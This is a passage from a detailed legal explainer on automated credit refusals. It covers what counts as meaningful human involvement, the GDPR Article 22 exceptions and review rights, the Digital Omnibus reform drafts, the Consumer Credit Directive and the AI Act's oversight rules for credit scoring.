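The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the concept into legislation by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

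ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists what the person should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
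- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In the earlier supervision example, an underwriter investigated 300 of 20,000 refusals. However good those checks were, the other 19,700 refusals would still be solely automated.

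The ICO's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is out for consultation and will inform a statutory code of practice. It was still not final in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Courts will have to take the finished code into account where relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

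California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, adopted in 2025, use a shorter test. They apply when a business replaces human decision-making, or uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations cover lending in principle, but California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs much of the customer data lenders hold.

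The three definitions mostly agree, but because their wording differs, the same review could count as meaningful under one and not another. The table covers reviews in which the underwriter has enough time and can change the outcome.

| Review | WP251 | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter knows what the score means but not how the model works | Probably meaningful | Probably not | Meaningful |
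| Underwriter checks only the data the model used | Doubtful | Possibly meaningful | Doubtful |
| Underwriter reads the whole file, but nobody can explain the score | Probably meaningful | Doubtful | Probably meaningful |

In the first case, the underwriter should understand the system's logic under the British draft, while California requires only that they can interpret and use its output. "Competence" in WP251 could mean knowing about lending, the model or both.

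An underwriter reviewing an automated decision might confirm that the model used the correct income but ignore a letter about a new job. WP251 and the Californian rules refer to all relevant information, whereas the British draft refers to the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO could still object to such a review, because the list in the British draft is not exhaustive.

The meaning of "decision" is also narrower in the British draft. If a person sets a simple rule and a computer merely applies it, the system may not be making a decision. The ICO's example is a business that accepts only certain payment cards. A lender might argue that its automatic refusal of every bankrupt applicant is the same kind of rule. Under the EU's GDPR, as noted earlier, that refusal is probably a solely automated decision.

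A bankruptcy rule uses personal information to determine whether someone should get credit, whereas a rule about payment cards does not evaluate the customer. This difference weakens the lender's argument. The draft sets no threshold for how complex a rule must be before applying it counts as a decision by the system.

### Authority to change the outcome

Suppose an underwriter can overrule a model's approvals but not its refusals. The model recommends 600 approvals and 400 refusals. The underwriter reads all 1,000 files and refuses another 60 people.

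The underwriter may have been meaningfully involved in the 540 approvals and the 60 extra refusals. The other 400 refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain, had no meaningful review. Their refusals are solely automated because nobody who read the files could change the result.

Letting an underwriter override an automated refusal does not necessarily make their involvement meaningful. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but TechDispatch reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

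Lenders can restrict a reviewer's authority without formally removing it. In 2019, the ICO said that reviewers should be confident they would not be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). An underwriter has reason to fear such a penalty if they lose a bonus when one approved borrower defaults but face no consequences for confirming a mistaken refusal.

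When an underwriter needs a manager's approval to override an automated decision, whether the review counts as meaningful depends on how the manager handles these requests. If the manager reads the underwriter's reasons and sometimes agrees, the two of them together have authority to change the outcome. If the manager routinely rejects overrides, the underwriter can only make suggestions.

### Competence and information

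Suppose an underwriter can see that an applicant scored 540, ten points below the cut-off, but can't see the applicant's credit report or income. Even if the underwriter is free to approve the loan, they can only follow the score or guess. An underwriter who approved a tenth of applicants at random would still not be considering the relevant data.

Adding the model's main reasons would help, but these come from the system too. An underwriter who reads "short credit history" can't tell from that whether the agency has mixed up two people. TechDispatch cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a system gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. An underwriter would also need the credit report and some way to check it.

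The underwriter needs to understand the documents as well as have them. Someone who has never assessed business accounts may have a self-employed applicant's whole file and still have no basis for disagreeing with the score.

An underwriter also needs to know where the model is weak. TechDispatch recommends training staff with examples of the system's mistakes and explaining what it can and cannot do. For instance, underwriters might learn that their model treats a recent immigrant's lack of a local credit history as evidence of risk. They should understand why an applicant with foreign bank statements may deserve a closer look, but they do not need to know how to calculate the score.

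### Time and actual consideration

None of the three definitions sets a minimum review time. TechDispatch notes that the time needed depends on the task. Checking whether a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows a driving offence.

A 30-second check by an underwriter may be meaningful if the refusal depends on one simple fact, such as whether the date of birth on a court judgment matches the applicant's. It probably isn't meaningful if the refusal depends on the applicant's overall finances, because the underwriter could not compare three months of bank statements with the applicant's stated income and spending in that time.

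Average times can hide this difference. Suppose an underwriter confirms 60 refusals in half an hour, an average of 30 seconds each. They might have spent ten seconds on each of 55 files and just over four minutes on each of the other five. The careful reviews do not make up for the quick ones, because each applicant has a separate decision.

#### The reviewer who never overrides

Meaningful involvement is hardest to establish when an underwriter always agrees with an accurate model. TechDispatch mentions VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. According to TechDispatch, this may reflect trust in the system, but it also raises doubts about whether the officers exercise their own judgement.

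In the ICO's 2019 account, decisions might effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system's outputs and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed them. Agreement alone was not enough to make a decision solely automated.

Whether a lack of overrides is significant depends on how many files the underwriter has reviewed. Suppose one file in 200 contains a mistake that a careful underwriter could notice, and this underwriter notices 80 per cent of them. They would override the model once in every 250 files on average. The chance of no overrides in 300 files is 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent, so a lack of overrides proves little. In 3,000 files, the chance is about six in a million, so having no overrides would almost certainly mean that the underwriter is not checking properly or that the model makes far fewer noticeable mistakes than the lender thinks.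 Test files with planted errors would help show which.

The British draft says that a review should have an "actual impact on the outcome". It makes more sense to read this as requiring that the result depend on the reviewer's assessment than as requiring the reviewer to change some decisions. If changes were required, a lender might lose meaningful involvement simply by improving its model, since reviewers would have fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose an underwriter reviewing an automated refusal checks a court judgment and would have approved the loan if the judgment had been against someone else. The underwriter took a meaningful part in the refusal even though they agreed with it.

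How much checking this requires is still uncertain. An underwriter might meet the Nuremberg appeal court's plausibility standard by scanning a list of scores for anything strange. The British draft seems to require more, because the reviewer must consider the factors behind each decision.

### Review before the decision takes effect

Suppose a lender's system emails a refusal at 10 pm. The next morning, an underwriter spends 20 minutes on the file, calls the applicant and approves the loan. The underwriter had authority, competence, information and time, but the refusal was already a solely automated decision. If the lender had held the email until after the review, the review would have counted as human involvement.

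The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses "human intervention" to mean a review after a solely automated decision, as distinct from human involvement in making the decision. In one ICO example, a bank automatically decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit and reviews the case only if the customer challenges the result. The original decision is still solely automated, even though the customer can challenge it.

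Human involvement can also come too early to be meaningful. The draft guidance does not count designing the system or entering data into it. A risk manager who sets the score cut-off at 550 does not decide an application that arrives six months later. Neither does a branch employee who types in the applicant's income and reads out the system's decision, even if the two spend half an hour together.

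The ICO gives an example of meaningful human involvement in which a human resources manager warns an employee for being late. A clocking-in system flags the lateness, but the manager reviews the records before issuing the warning. Similarly, a lender could let its model recommend reducing a credit limit and have an underwriter examine the account before the reduction takes effect.

### Records that could prove involvement

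The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how a person was involved in the decision. The AEPD likewise says they should record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of a project's risks to people's privacy and other rights. The assessment can show how the lender intended its reviews to work but, like Uber's protocols, it cannot show what an underwriter did on a particular day.

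For an individual refusal, a lender might keep:

- the model's recommendation and when the underwriter saw it
- the time of the underwriter's decision and of the message to the applicant
- which documents the underwriter opened
- any questions to the applicant and the answers
- the facts that persuaded the underwriter to follow or override the recommendation.

Suppose an applicant challenges a refusal based on a court judgment. The note "score reviewed, refusal confirmed" would be weak evidence of meaningful involvement, especially if the same words appeared in 500 other files. A note that the name, address and date of birth matched those on the judgment, and that the applicant confirmed the debt by telephone, would be much stronger evidence.

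Timestamps can undermine a lender's claim that an underwriter meaningfully reviewed a decision. If the underwriter confirmed a refusal six seconds after opening the file, a detailed reason would look suspicious. A longer gap is only weak evidence of meaningful review, because the underwriter may have left the file open while doing something else.

The most useful evidence may be the provisional decision described earlier, which the underwriter records before seeing the score. If the underwriter wrote "refuse, because the repayments would exceed spare income" before seeing a low score, the lender can show that a person assessed the case.

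Lenders also need figures for the whole process: how many recommendations each underwriter overrides in each direction, how often they request more information, and how many files they handle in a day. If a lender refers 4,000 applications a month to four underwriters who each have 160 working hours, they have an average of 9.6 minutes per file, so they cannot be spending half an hour on each one.

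Overall figures on underwriters' reviews can make a lender's account of human involvement more or less believable, but they cannot replace the record of an individual decision. If underwriters request documents in 30 per cent of cases and reverse 8 per cent of the model's refusals, their reviews are probably more than symbolic in general. An underwriter may still have confirmed the model's decision on a particular applicant in six seconds, and a court would have to classify that individual decision.

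## When automated credit decisions are allowed, and the right to human intervention

A lender that refuses credit without meaningful human involvement needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR. The decision must be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must also have a person reconsider the decision if the applicant asks. From 20 November 2026, a new EU directive gives many borrowers a similar right even when a person made the decision with a computer's help.

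### The three exceptions

| Exception | What an online lender has to show | Source of the applicant's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Leaving the decision to a computer is necessary for agreeing or running the loan | Article 22(3) GDPR |
| Law | A law that applies to the lender authorises the automated decision | That law itself |
| Explicit consent | The applicant freely and expressly agreed to an automated decision | Article 22(3) GDPR |

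The contract exception covers existing accounts as well as new applications. If a bank's system blocks a card because someone seems to be using it in two countries at once, the bank can easily argue that the automatic block is necessary, since no employee could react within seconds. A loan application is less urgent. The lender does need to assess whether the applicant is likely to repay, and EU law obliges it to do so before granting consumer credit, but it is disputed whether a computer has to make that assessment alone.

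The second exception applies only if a law both authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as possible uses. German law contains such a provision for some insurance decisions, but the SCHUFA litigation left serious doubt about whether Germany has a valid one for credit scores. A general duty to assess creditworthiness probably doesn't authorise automated decisions, because a lender can fulfil it by employing human underwriters.

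To give explicit consent, an applicant must clearly state that they agree to an automated decision, for example by ticking an empty box next to a sentence that explains it. A clause in the terms and conditions is not enough. The consent must also be free, which is doubtful when ticking the box is the only way to get the loan. A lender could solve this by offering a choice, at the same price, between an automated decision within a minute and an underwriter's decision within two working days. If the underwriter's decision took six weeks or cost €50, applicants who needed the money would have little real choice.

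A lender that offers every applicant a human underwriter will find it hard to argue that automated decisions are necessary. A lender with no underwriters can make that argument more easily, but will struggle to show that its applicants consented freely. Lenders therefore have to decide whether they are relying on necessity or consent before they design the application process.

As a further limit, an automated decision may rest on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership, only if the applicant has explicitly consented to their use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A lender can use such data unintentionally. For example, the bank transactions an applicant shares may reveal union dues and payments to a clinic, and a model trained on every transaction could give weight to both.

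### Is automation necessary if a person could decide?

The WP251 guidelines interpret the contract exception strictly. The lender has to show that automation is necessary, and it is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The guidelines accept that large numbers can make human involvement impractical, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses a computer to remove the irrelevant ones.

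The Court of Justice of the European Union was similarly strict in a 2023 case about Meta, the owner of Facebook. It held that processing personal data is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the contract and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. The case concerned Article 6 of the GDPR, which covers the use of personal data in general, so it doesn't settle what "necessary" means in Article 22, but it makes a lenient reading harder to defend.

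Lenders can reply that speed may be part of what the customer is buying, as when someone at a checkout wants to pay for a washing machine in instalments. This is less convincing for a five-year loan. Lenders can also argue that underwriters would decide less accurately, and that an alternative that works much worse is not an effective one. The car lender in Jansen and colleagues' experiment had good evidence for this, but many lenders have never compared underwriters' decisions with automated ones.

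The third reply is that there are too many applications for people to review. The online lender in the supervision example receives 50,000 applications a month and refuses 20,000. At the pace in that example, reading every application would take about 104 underwriters and, at €20 per review, cost €1 million a month.

However, the lender could keep its automatic approvals, which few applicants want to contest, and have people decide only the cases that the model would refuse. This would take about 42 underwriters and cost €400,000 a month, or roughly €13 for each of the 30,000 loans the lender grants in that time. Using the earlier figures of a €300 gain on a repaid loan and a €2,700 loss on a default, the average loan earns €150 if 5 per cent of borrowers default, so the reviews would cost about 9 per cent of that profit.

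That is a substantial cost, and the lender would gain nothing from most of the reviews, because they would confirm refusals far from the cut-off. But this lender would struggle to justify automatic refusals if "necessary" means that no workable alternative exists. If it means only that the decision serves the contract, the number of underwriters is irrelevant.

### The proposal to relax the test

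The European Commission proposed a more lenient rule in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under the same three conditions. It would also have let lenders use the contract exception "even if a human alternative exists", as the law firm Philip Lee summarises it.

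Under the one limit in the Commission's explanatory recital, a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. A lender that could predict repayment equally well without applicants' phone locations would have to leave them out. The comparison was only between automated solutions, so this limit would never have required the lender to use a human underwriter.

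AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected to the package partly because it would make automated decision-making easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's main protections against harmful automated decisions, and the Commission's plan as an attempt to weaken it. The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Datenschutz-Reform* that they sharply criticised the Commission's new definition of personal data.

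#### What the national governments changed

Member state governments negotiate in the Council of the EU, which must agree the new law with the European Parliament. Their first compromise draft, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the Commission's plan for Article 22, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of changes to the article's structure.

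The easier test then reappeared in recital 38. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April explaining the second draft, says that the text keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the recital would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft of 21 May, dealt with the necessity test in the same recital.

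Moving the test from the article to a recital makes it less secure for lenders. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital cannot override it. Suppose an applicant shows that a lender had underwriters available and still refused her automatically. Under the Commission's version, the article itself would have required the court to disregard the underwriters. Under the April version, the court would have to reconcile the recital with the word "necessary" and with its own strict reading in the Meta case. It would probably follow the recital, since the legislators would have written it to settle this point.

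Supporters of the reform also dislike this method. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for cutting back the binding text across the package and expanding the recitals, which leaves regulators more power to interpret the law. For Article 22, data protection authorities that take a strict view of necessity could therefore keep arguing for it.

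#### The mandate of October 2026

The Council had expected to settle its position in June. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by AAVIT, an industry association that opposed a quick decision, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments agreed on their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. *AI* (2026), a critical account by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, reports that the Council published the text the next day as document ST 14756/26.

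Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes to the rules on research, AI, data breaches and excessive requests, but none to those on automated decisions, which is consistent with the prohibition staying in place. The summary is weak evidence about recital 38 because it is short and could easily omit it, and the spring drafts are no substitute for the mandate's wording. A lender hoping to rely on the easier test should check the recital in the October document.

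The mandate is also only the Council's opening position. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to the law firm's summary of 24 November. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), citing noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members have so far defended the existing rules, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. EU leaders wanted all such packages agreed by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the mandate, but this package now looks unlikely to meet that deadline.

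Until a final text takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, and no recital relaxes its test. A lender that relies on the drafts to automate refusals today takes a legal risk.

### What the lender owes an applicant after refusal

Article 22(3) requires a lender that relies on the contract or on consent to give the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. If the lender relies on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

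The rights to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision are distinct. Suppose a system refuses an applicant a loan because it treats her monthly salary of €3,200 as her annual salary, and she reports the error to a call centre agent. If the agent only reads out the reasons for refusal, she has spoken to a person but nobody has intervened in the decision. If the agent adds her comment to the file and no one reads it, she has expressed her view without effect. She has been able to contest the decision only if someone checks the salary against her payslip and can approve the loan.

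An applicant does not have to prove a mistake before asking for a review, and she may not know of one yet. A lender that demands "new evidence" before a person will look at the case adds a condition that Article 22(3) does not contain.

Under the GDPR's general rules, a lender must respond to such a request free of charge, without undue delay and normally within one month. It can take up to two months longer if the request is complex. A lawful response could therefore still come too late for someone who needs credit to replace a boiler in winter.

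### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

An applicant can do little with the right to contest a decision if she doesn't know why she was refused. Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, though the preamble does, and Article 15 contains the right to information about a decision's logic that was central to the SCHUFA ruling. Scholars argued for years over whether this right required a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

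The Court of Justice decided the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency argued that its trade secrets excused it from disclosing more, but lost in Austria's federal administrative court. The woman then tried to have that decision enforced, but the city of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already explained enough. The dispute over enforcement then reached the Court of Justice.

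The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The agency has to explain these concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement, because most people could not use either. The Court linked the explanation to Article 22(3), because people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively give their view of it or contest it.

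The judgment suggests showing applicants how different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might write to an applicant with a score of 540: "If you had been using less than 80 per cent of your card limits, an underwriter would have considered your application." She can check this against her statements and see what she could change.

An explanation for refusing credit is only as useful as the facts the lender chooses to include. Suppose a credit agency has attached another person's court judgment to an applicant's file. The lender could truthfully tell her that an extra €400 of monthly income would have led to approval. She would learn nothing about the judgment and would probably give up. If the lender also listed the facts that most influenced her score, she would have a chance to find the error.

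#### Trade secrets

A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

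Companies have a reason to keep their scoring formulas secret, because someone who collected thousands of explanations could work out much of a formula and perhaps learn how to manipulate it. But one applicant who learns that an unpaid phone bill lowered her score cannot reconstruct a model with hundreds of inputs. The trade secret argument is therefore strongest against disclosing exact weights, which applicants seldom need.

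The Digital Omnibus may also affect this route. AK Europa objected that the Commission's proposal would let people use their right of access only for data protection purposes. A lender might then refuse an access request from an applicant who wanted an explanation mainly to get a loan. The applicant could reply that contesting an automated decision is itself a right under data protection law. According to *Datenschutz-Reform*, the Council's first draft was much narrower and allowed refusal only for large numbers of near-identical requests made purely to cause harm.

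### The Berlin and Hamburg fines

Two German authorities have fined financial companies for failing to explain automatic refusals of credit cards. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000. A customer had applied for a card on the bank's website, giving his income, occupation and personal details. An algorithm used his answers and data from other sources to reject the application, and the bank gave him no specific reason.

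The customer had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score, so he asked why the bank had refused him. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and would not say why it considered him a poor risk. The commissioner found that he could not sensibly contest the refusal without knowing its basis. She held that the bank had breached its duties of transparency and access to information, as well as Article 22(3). The bank admitted the breach and had already changed some of its procedures, which reduced the fine.

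In September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000. Its system had refused several customers' credit card applications although they had good credit, and when they asked for reasons, the company did not answer adequately. The authority lowered the fine because this company also cooperated and improved its procedures.

Both fines concerned what the companies told customers after the refusals, so they give little guidance on when automation is necessary for a contract. But they show that a lender can be fined even when it follows its own lending rules perfectly. The Berlin commissioner fined the bank because it could not or would not tell the customer why it had refused him a card, and did not have to decide whether he deserved one.

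### The Consumer Credit Directive

Under Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer can request human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This wording avoids much of the argument about what counts as a solely automated decision. For example, the directive covers an underwriter's careful decision based on a computed score, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

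The directive also defines human intervention more fully than the GDPR. The consumer can:

- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- express their point of view to the lender
- request a review of both the creditworthiness assessment and the decision on the loan.

Under the directive, a lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Applicants should therefore learn from the refusal message that processing was automated, whereas under the GDPR they may have to work this out from a privacy notice.

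The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not business loans or loans secured on a home. The table compares the two laws on the assumption that any solely automated decision is based on the contract or on consent.

| Case | Human intervention under Article 22 GDPR | Human intervention under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Computer refuses a €6,000 personal loan | Yes | Yes |
| Underwriter refuses it after a careful review that includes a credit score | No | Yes |
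| Underwriter refuses it after reading only paper payslips and bank statements | No | No |
| Computer refuses a mortgage | Yes | No |
| Computer refuses a business loan to a self-employed plumber | Yes | No |

The second case removes an incentive to add people for show. Under the GDPR alone, a lender that can prove meaningful human involvement doesn't need an exception or have to offer a review. Under the directive, it must still offer the consumer a review, so having staff rubber-stamp decisions would not exempt it. The lender would still have a reason to involve people properly, because it would then not have to show that automation is necessary.

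The scope of "involves" is less clear. An underwriter might type someone's income and rent into a spreadsheet that subtracts the rent from the income. This is literally automated processing, since a computer handles personal data. But the duty to explain the "logic and risks" of the processing fits a scoring model much better than a subtraction. A lender could reasonably offer the review in both cases, because telling them apart could cost more than the few extra reviews.

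The directive does not clearly authorise solely automated decisions either. It assumes that lenders use automated processing and gives consumers rights when this happens. A lender that decides entirely by computer will therefore probably still need one of the three exceptions in the GDPR.

#### National law

A directive binds member states, which must write its rules into their own law. They had until 20 November 2025 to adopt those laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026. France adopted an ordinance for this purpose in September 2025.

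The timetable matters to applicants because a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country's law is late or incomplete, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot create a right that the wording of that law excludes. Until that country's new rules are in place, an applicant may have to rely on Article 22 and show that no person was meaningfully involved in the refusal.

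### One refusal, from request to fresh decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a €6,000 loan from the example lender. The lender approves applications with a default probability below 10 per cent, but refers those between 7.6 and 12.2 per cent to an underwriter. The model estimates her probability at 16 per cent, and the system refuses her application within a minute. The refusal message says the decision was automatic and includes a link for requesting a review.

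Two days later she asks for an explanation and a review. The lender replies that an unpaid €240 phone bill influenced the decision most, followed by card balances at 90 per cent of her limits and only four months in her job. It adds that without the bill, an underwriter would have considered her application.

She now knows what evidence to send. The phone company confirms in a letter that it charged her by mistake after she cancelled her contract. A new statement shows that she has since reduced her card balances to 45 per cent of the limits. Her employment records show that she changed employers four months ago but has worked as a nurse for six years.

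A senior underwriter who took no part in the first decision reads the file. The result depends on how much of the file the underwriter reconsiders.

| What the underwriter takes into account | Model's estimate | Expected profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original data only | 16% | −€180 | Refuse |
| The phone company's letter | 11% | −€30 | Refuse, unless other facts favour approval |
| The letter and the lower card balances | 9% | €30 | Approve |
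| The letter, the balances and six years as a nurse | No new estimate | Probably above €30 | Approve with more confidence |

The last row has no new estimate because the model records only how long someone has been with their current employer. The underwriter approves the loan, records why, and tells the applicant.

The lender should also tell the credit reference agency about the mistaken bill, and the applicant can demand a correction directly from the agency. If the record isn't corrected, the next lender's system may refuse her for the same reason.

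### What the reviewer has to reconsider

In the narrowest review, the reviewer would check only whether the system applied the cut-off correctly to the data it had. In this example it did, so the refusal would stand even though one of the facts behind it was wrong. Such a review can't satisfy the right to contest a decision. Under the WP251 guidelines, the reviewer would also have to consider the phone company's letter.

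Correcting the bill and running the model again is better, but it may not be enough. If the system sends out the new result without anyone considering it, the lender has made a second solely automated decision. The applicant would then have the right to contest that decision too, and the process could repeat.

It is less clear whether the underwriter must consider the lower card balances, because she repaid the debt after the refusal. A lender could say that the original decision was right at the time and ask her to apply again. The GDPR does not settle this. The directive entitles her to a review of both the assessment and the decision to grant credit, which makes more sense if the lender looks at her current finances. A new application could also add another search to her credit file, and some scoring models lower a person's score for recent searches.

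Policy rules raise a harder problem. Under the appeals procedure in Fair4All Finance's British guide, the reviewer checks only that the system applied such a rule correctly. If an EU lender copied this procedure, an applicant who went over her card limits because her employer paid her late could not change the outcome, whatever evidence she sent.

A lender can keep its own criteria and still let a senior reviewer make exceptions. The reviewer could then accept the late salary as an explanation in one case and refuse another applicant whose balances have been over the limit for a year. Neither law gives anyone a right to a loan, and a lender doesn't have to abandon a sensible rule because one person dislikes it. The directive also forbids granting credit to someone who is unlikely to repay. But if no exception is ever possible, asking for a person to intervene is pointless, and a court could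 well conclude that the lender has not provided the safeguard.

Neither Article 22 nor the directive expressly requires a reviewer who was not involved in the original decision. This makes little difference when a computer refused the application, but if an underwriter refused it, the same person could end up doing the directive's review and may simply defend the refusal. A lender that wants the review to be worthwhile should give the file to one of the underwriter's colleagues.

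The reviewer may also refuse again. If the phone company's letter had concerned a different bill, the estimate would have stayed well above the cut-off even with the lower card balances, and her six years as a nurse might not have outweighed it. The lender would then have met its obligations if the underwriter had considered her evidence, had the power to approve the loan, and told her why that evidence was not enough. If the lender wrote only "We have reviewed your application and our decision remains unchanged", she could not sensibly contest the refusal, just as the bank's customer in Berlin could not.

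## Human oversight under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the systems that lenders use to assess individuals. The Act divides responsibility for this between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that buys a scoring system from a software company is the deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both. For credit scoring, most of these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

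### Which credit systems are high-risk

Point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. According to the Act's preamble, such systems determine people's access to money and to essentials such as housing, electricity and telephone services, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones. The point covers a system that scores a self-employed plumber for a business loan, because she is a natural person, but not a system that scores only limited companies.

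Systems used to detect financial fraud are exempt. The exemption covers, for example, a system that flags an application as possible fraud because the same telephone number appears on 12 others. If the lender also uses the result to estimate whether the applicant will repay, the system is helping to assess creditworthiness, and the exemption probably no longer covers that use.

Article 6(3) has a more general exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare an assessment that a person will make. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may rely too heavily even on a system meant only to support them. The exception matters less for credit, because Article 6(3) also keeps every listed system that profiles people in the high-risk category, and credit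 scoring is a form of profiling.

### Is a traditional scorecard an AI system?

These rules apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that operate with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An AI system may adapt after deployment, but does not have to. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definition.

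Many lenders still use logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total *z* into a probability of default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Suppose *z* starts at −3, a missed payment adds 1.2, and nearly full credit cards add 0.8. An applicant with neither problem has a 5 per cent probability of default, and one with both has 27 per cent.

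If a credit manager chose those weights from experience, the scorecard is probably not an AI system, because the preamble excludes rules defined only by people. The 21 policy rules in Fair4All Finance's guide would be outside the Act for the same reason. If a computer estimated the weights from 50,000 past loans, it is less clear whether the scorecard is an AI system.

A lender could argue that a scorecard is not an AI system by relying on the European Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, and name linear and logistic regression as examples. The stated reason is that such methods can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under the guidelines, many years of use is a sign of this, and lenders have used credit scoring since the 1950s. This argument is stronger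 than the claim that a finished scorecard only does arithmetic, because a neural network also applies fixed weights after training and is undoubtedly an AI system.

But that passage is about optimisation, whereas a scorecard predicts how a person will behave. Excluding logistic regression would also leave out much of the credit scoring that point 5(b) seems intended to cover. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

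Some lenders combine the two approaches, for example by using a machine-learning model to find useful combinations of facts and then putting these into a logistic regression. According to *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models in Banking* (2025), an article by the consultancy Advisense, the EBA wants such hybrids assessed case by case, looking at the system's core function. A machine-learning part that determines most of the score would be hard to call peripheral.

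The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. They were still a draft when the amending law appeared in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss. O'Connor, in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, expects the guidelines to have significant implications for lenders that use AI to assess creditworthiness.

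The choice of technique makes little difference to applicants, because with either kind of model a lender could refuse someone over another person's court judgment. A lender that is unsure whether the Act covers its scorecard would be wise to follow the oversight rules anyway, since it needs most of the same controls to run the scorecard well. The GDPR still applies to decisions made with the scorecard, even if the Act does not.

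### The five abilities in Article 14

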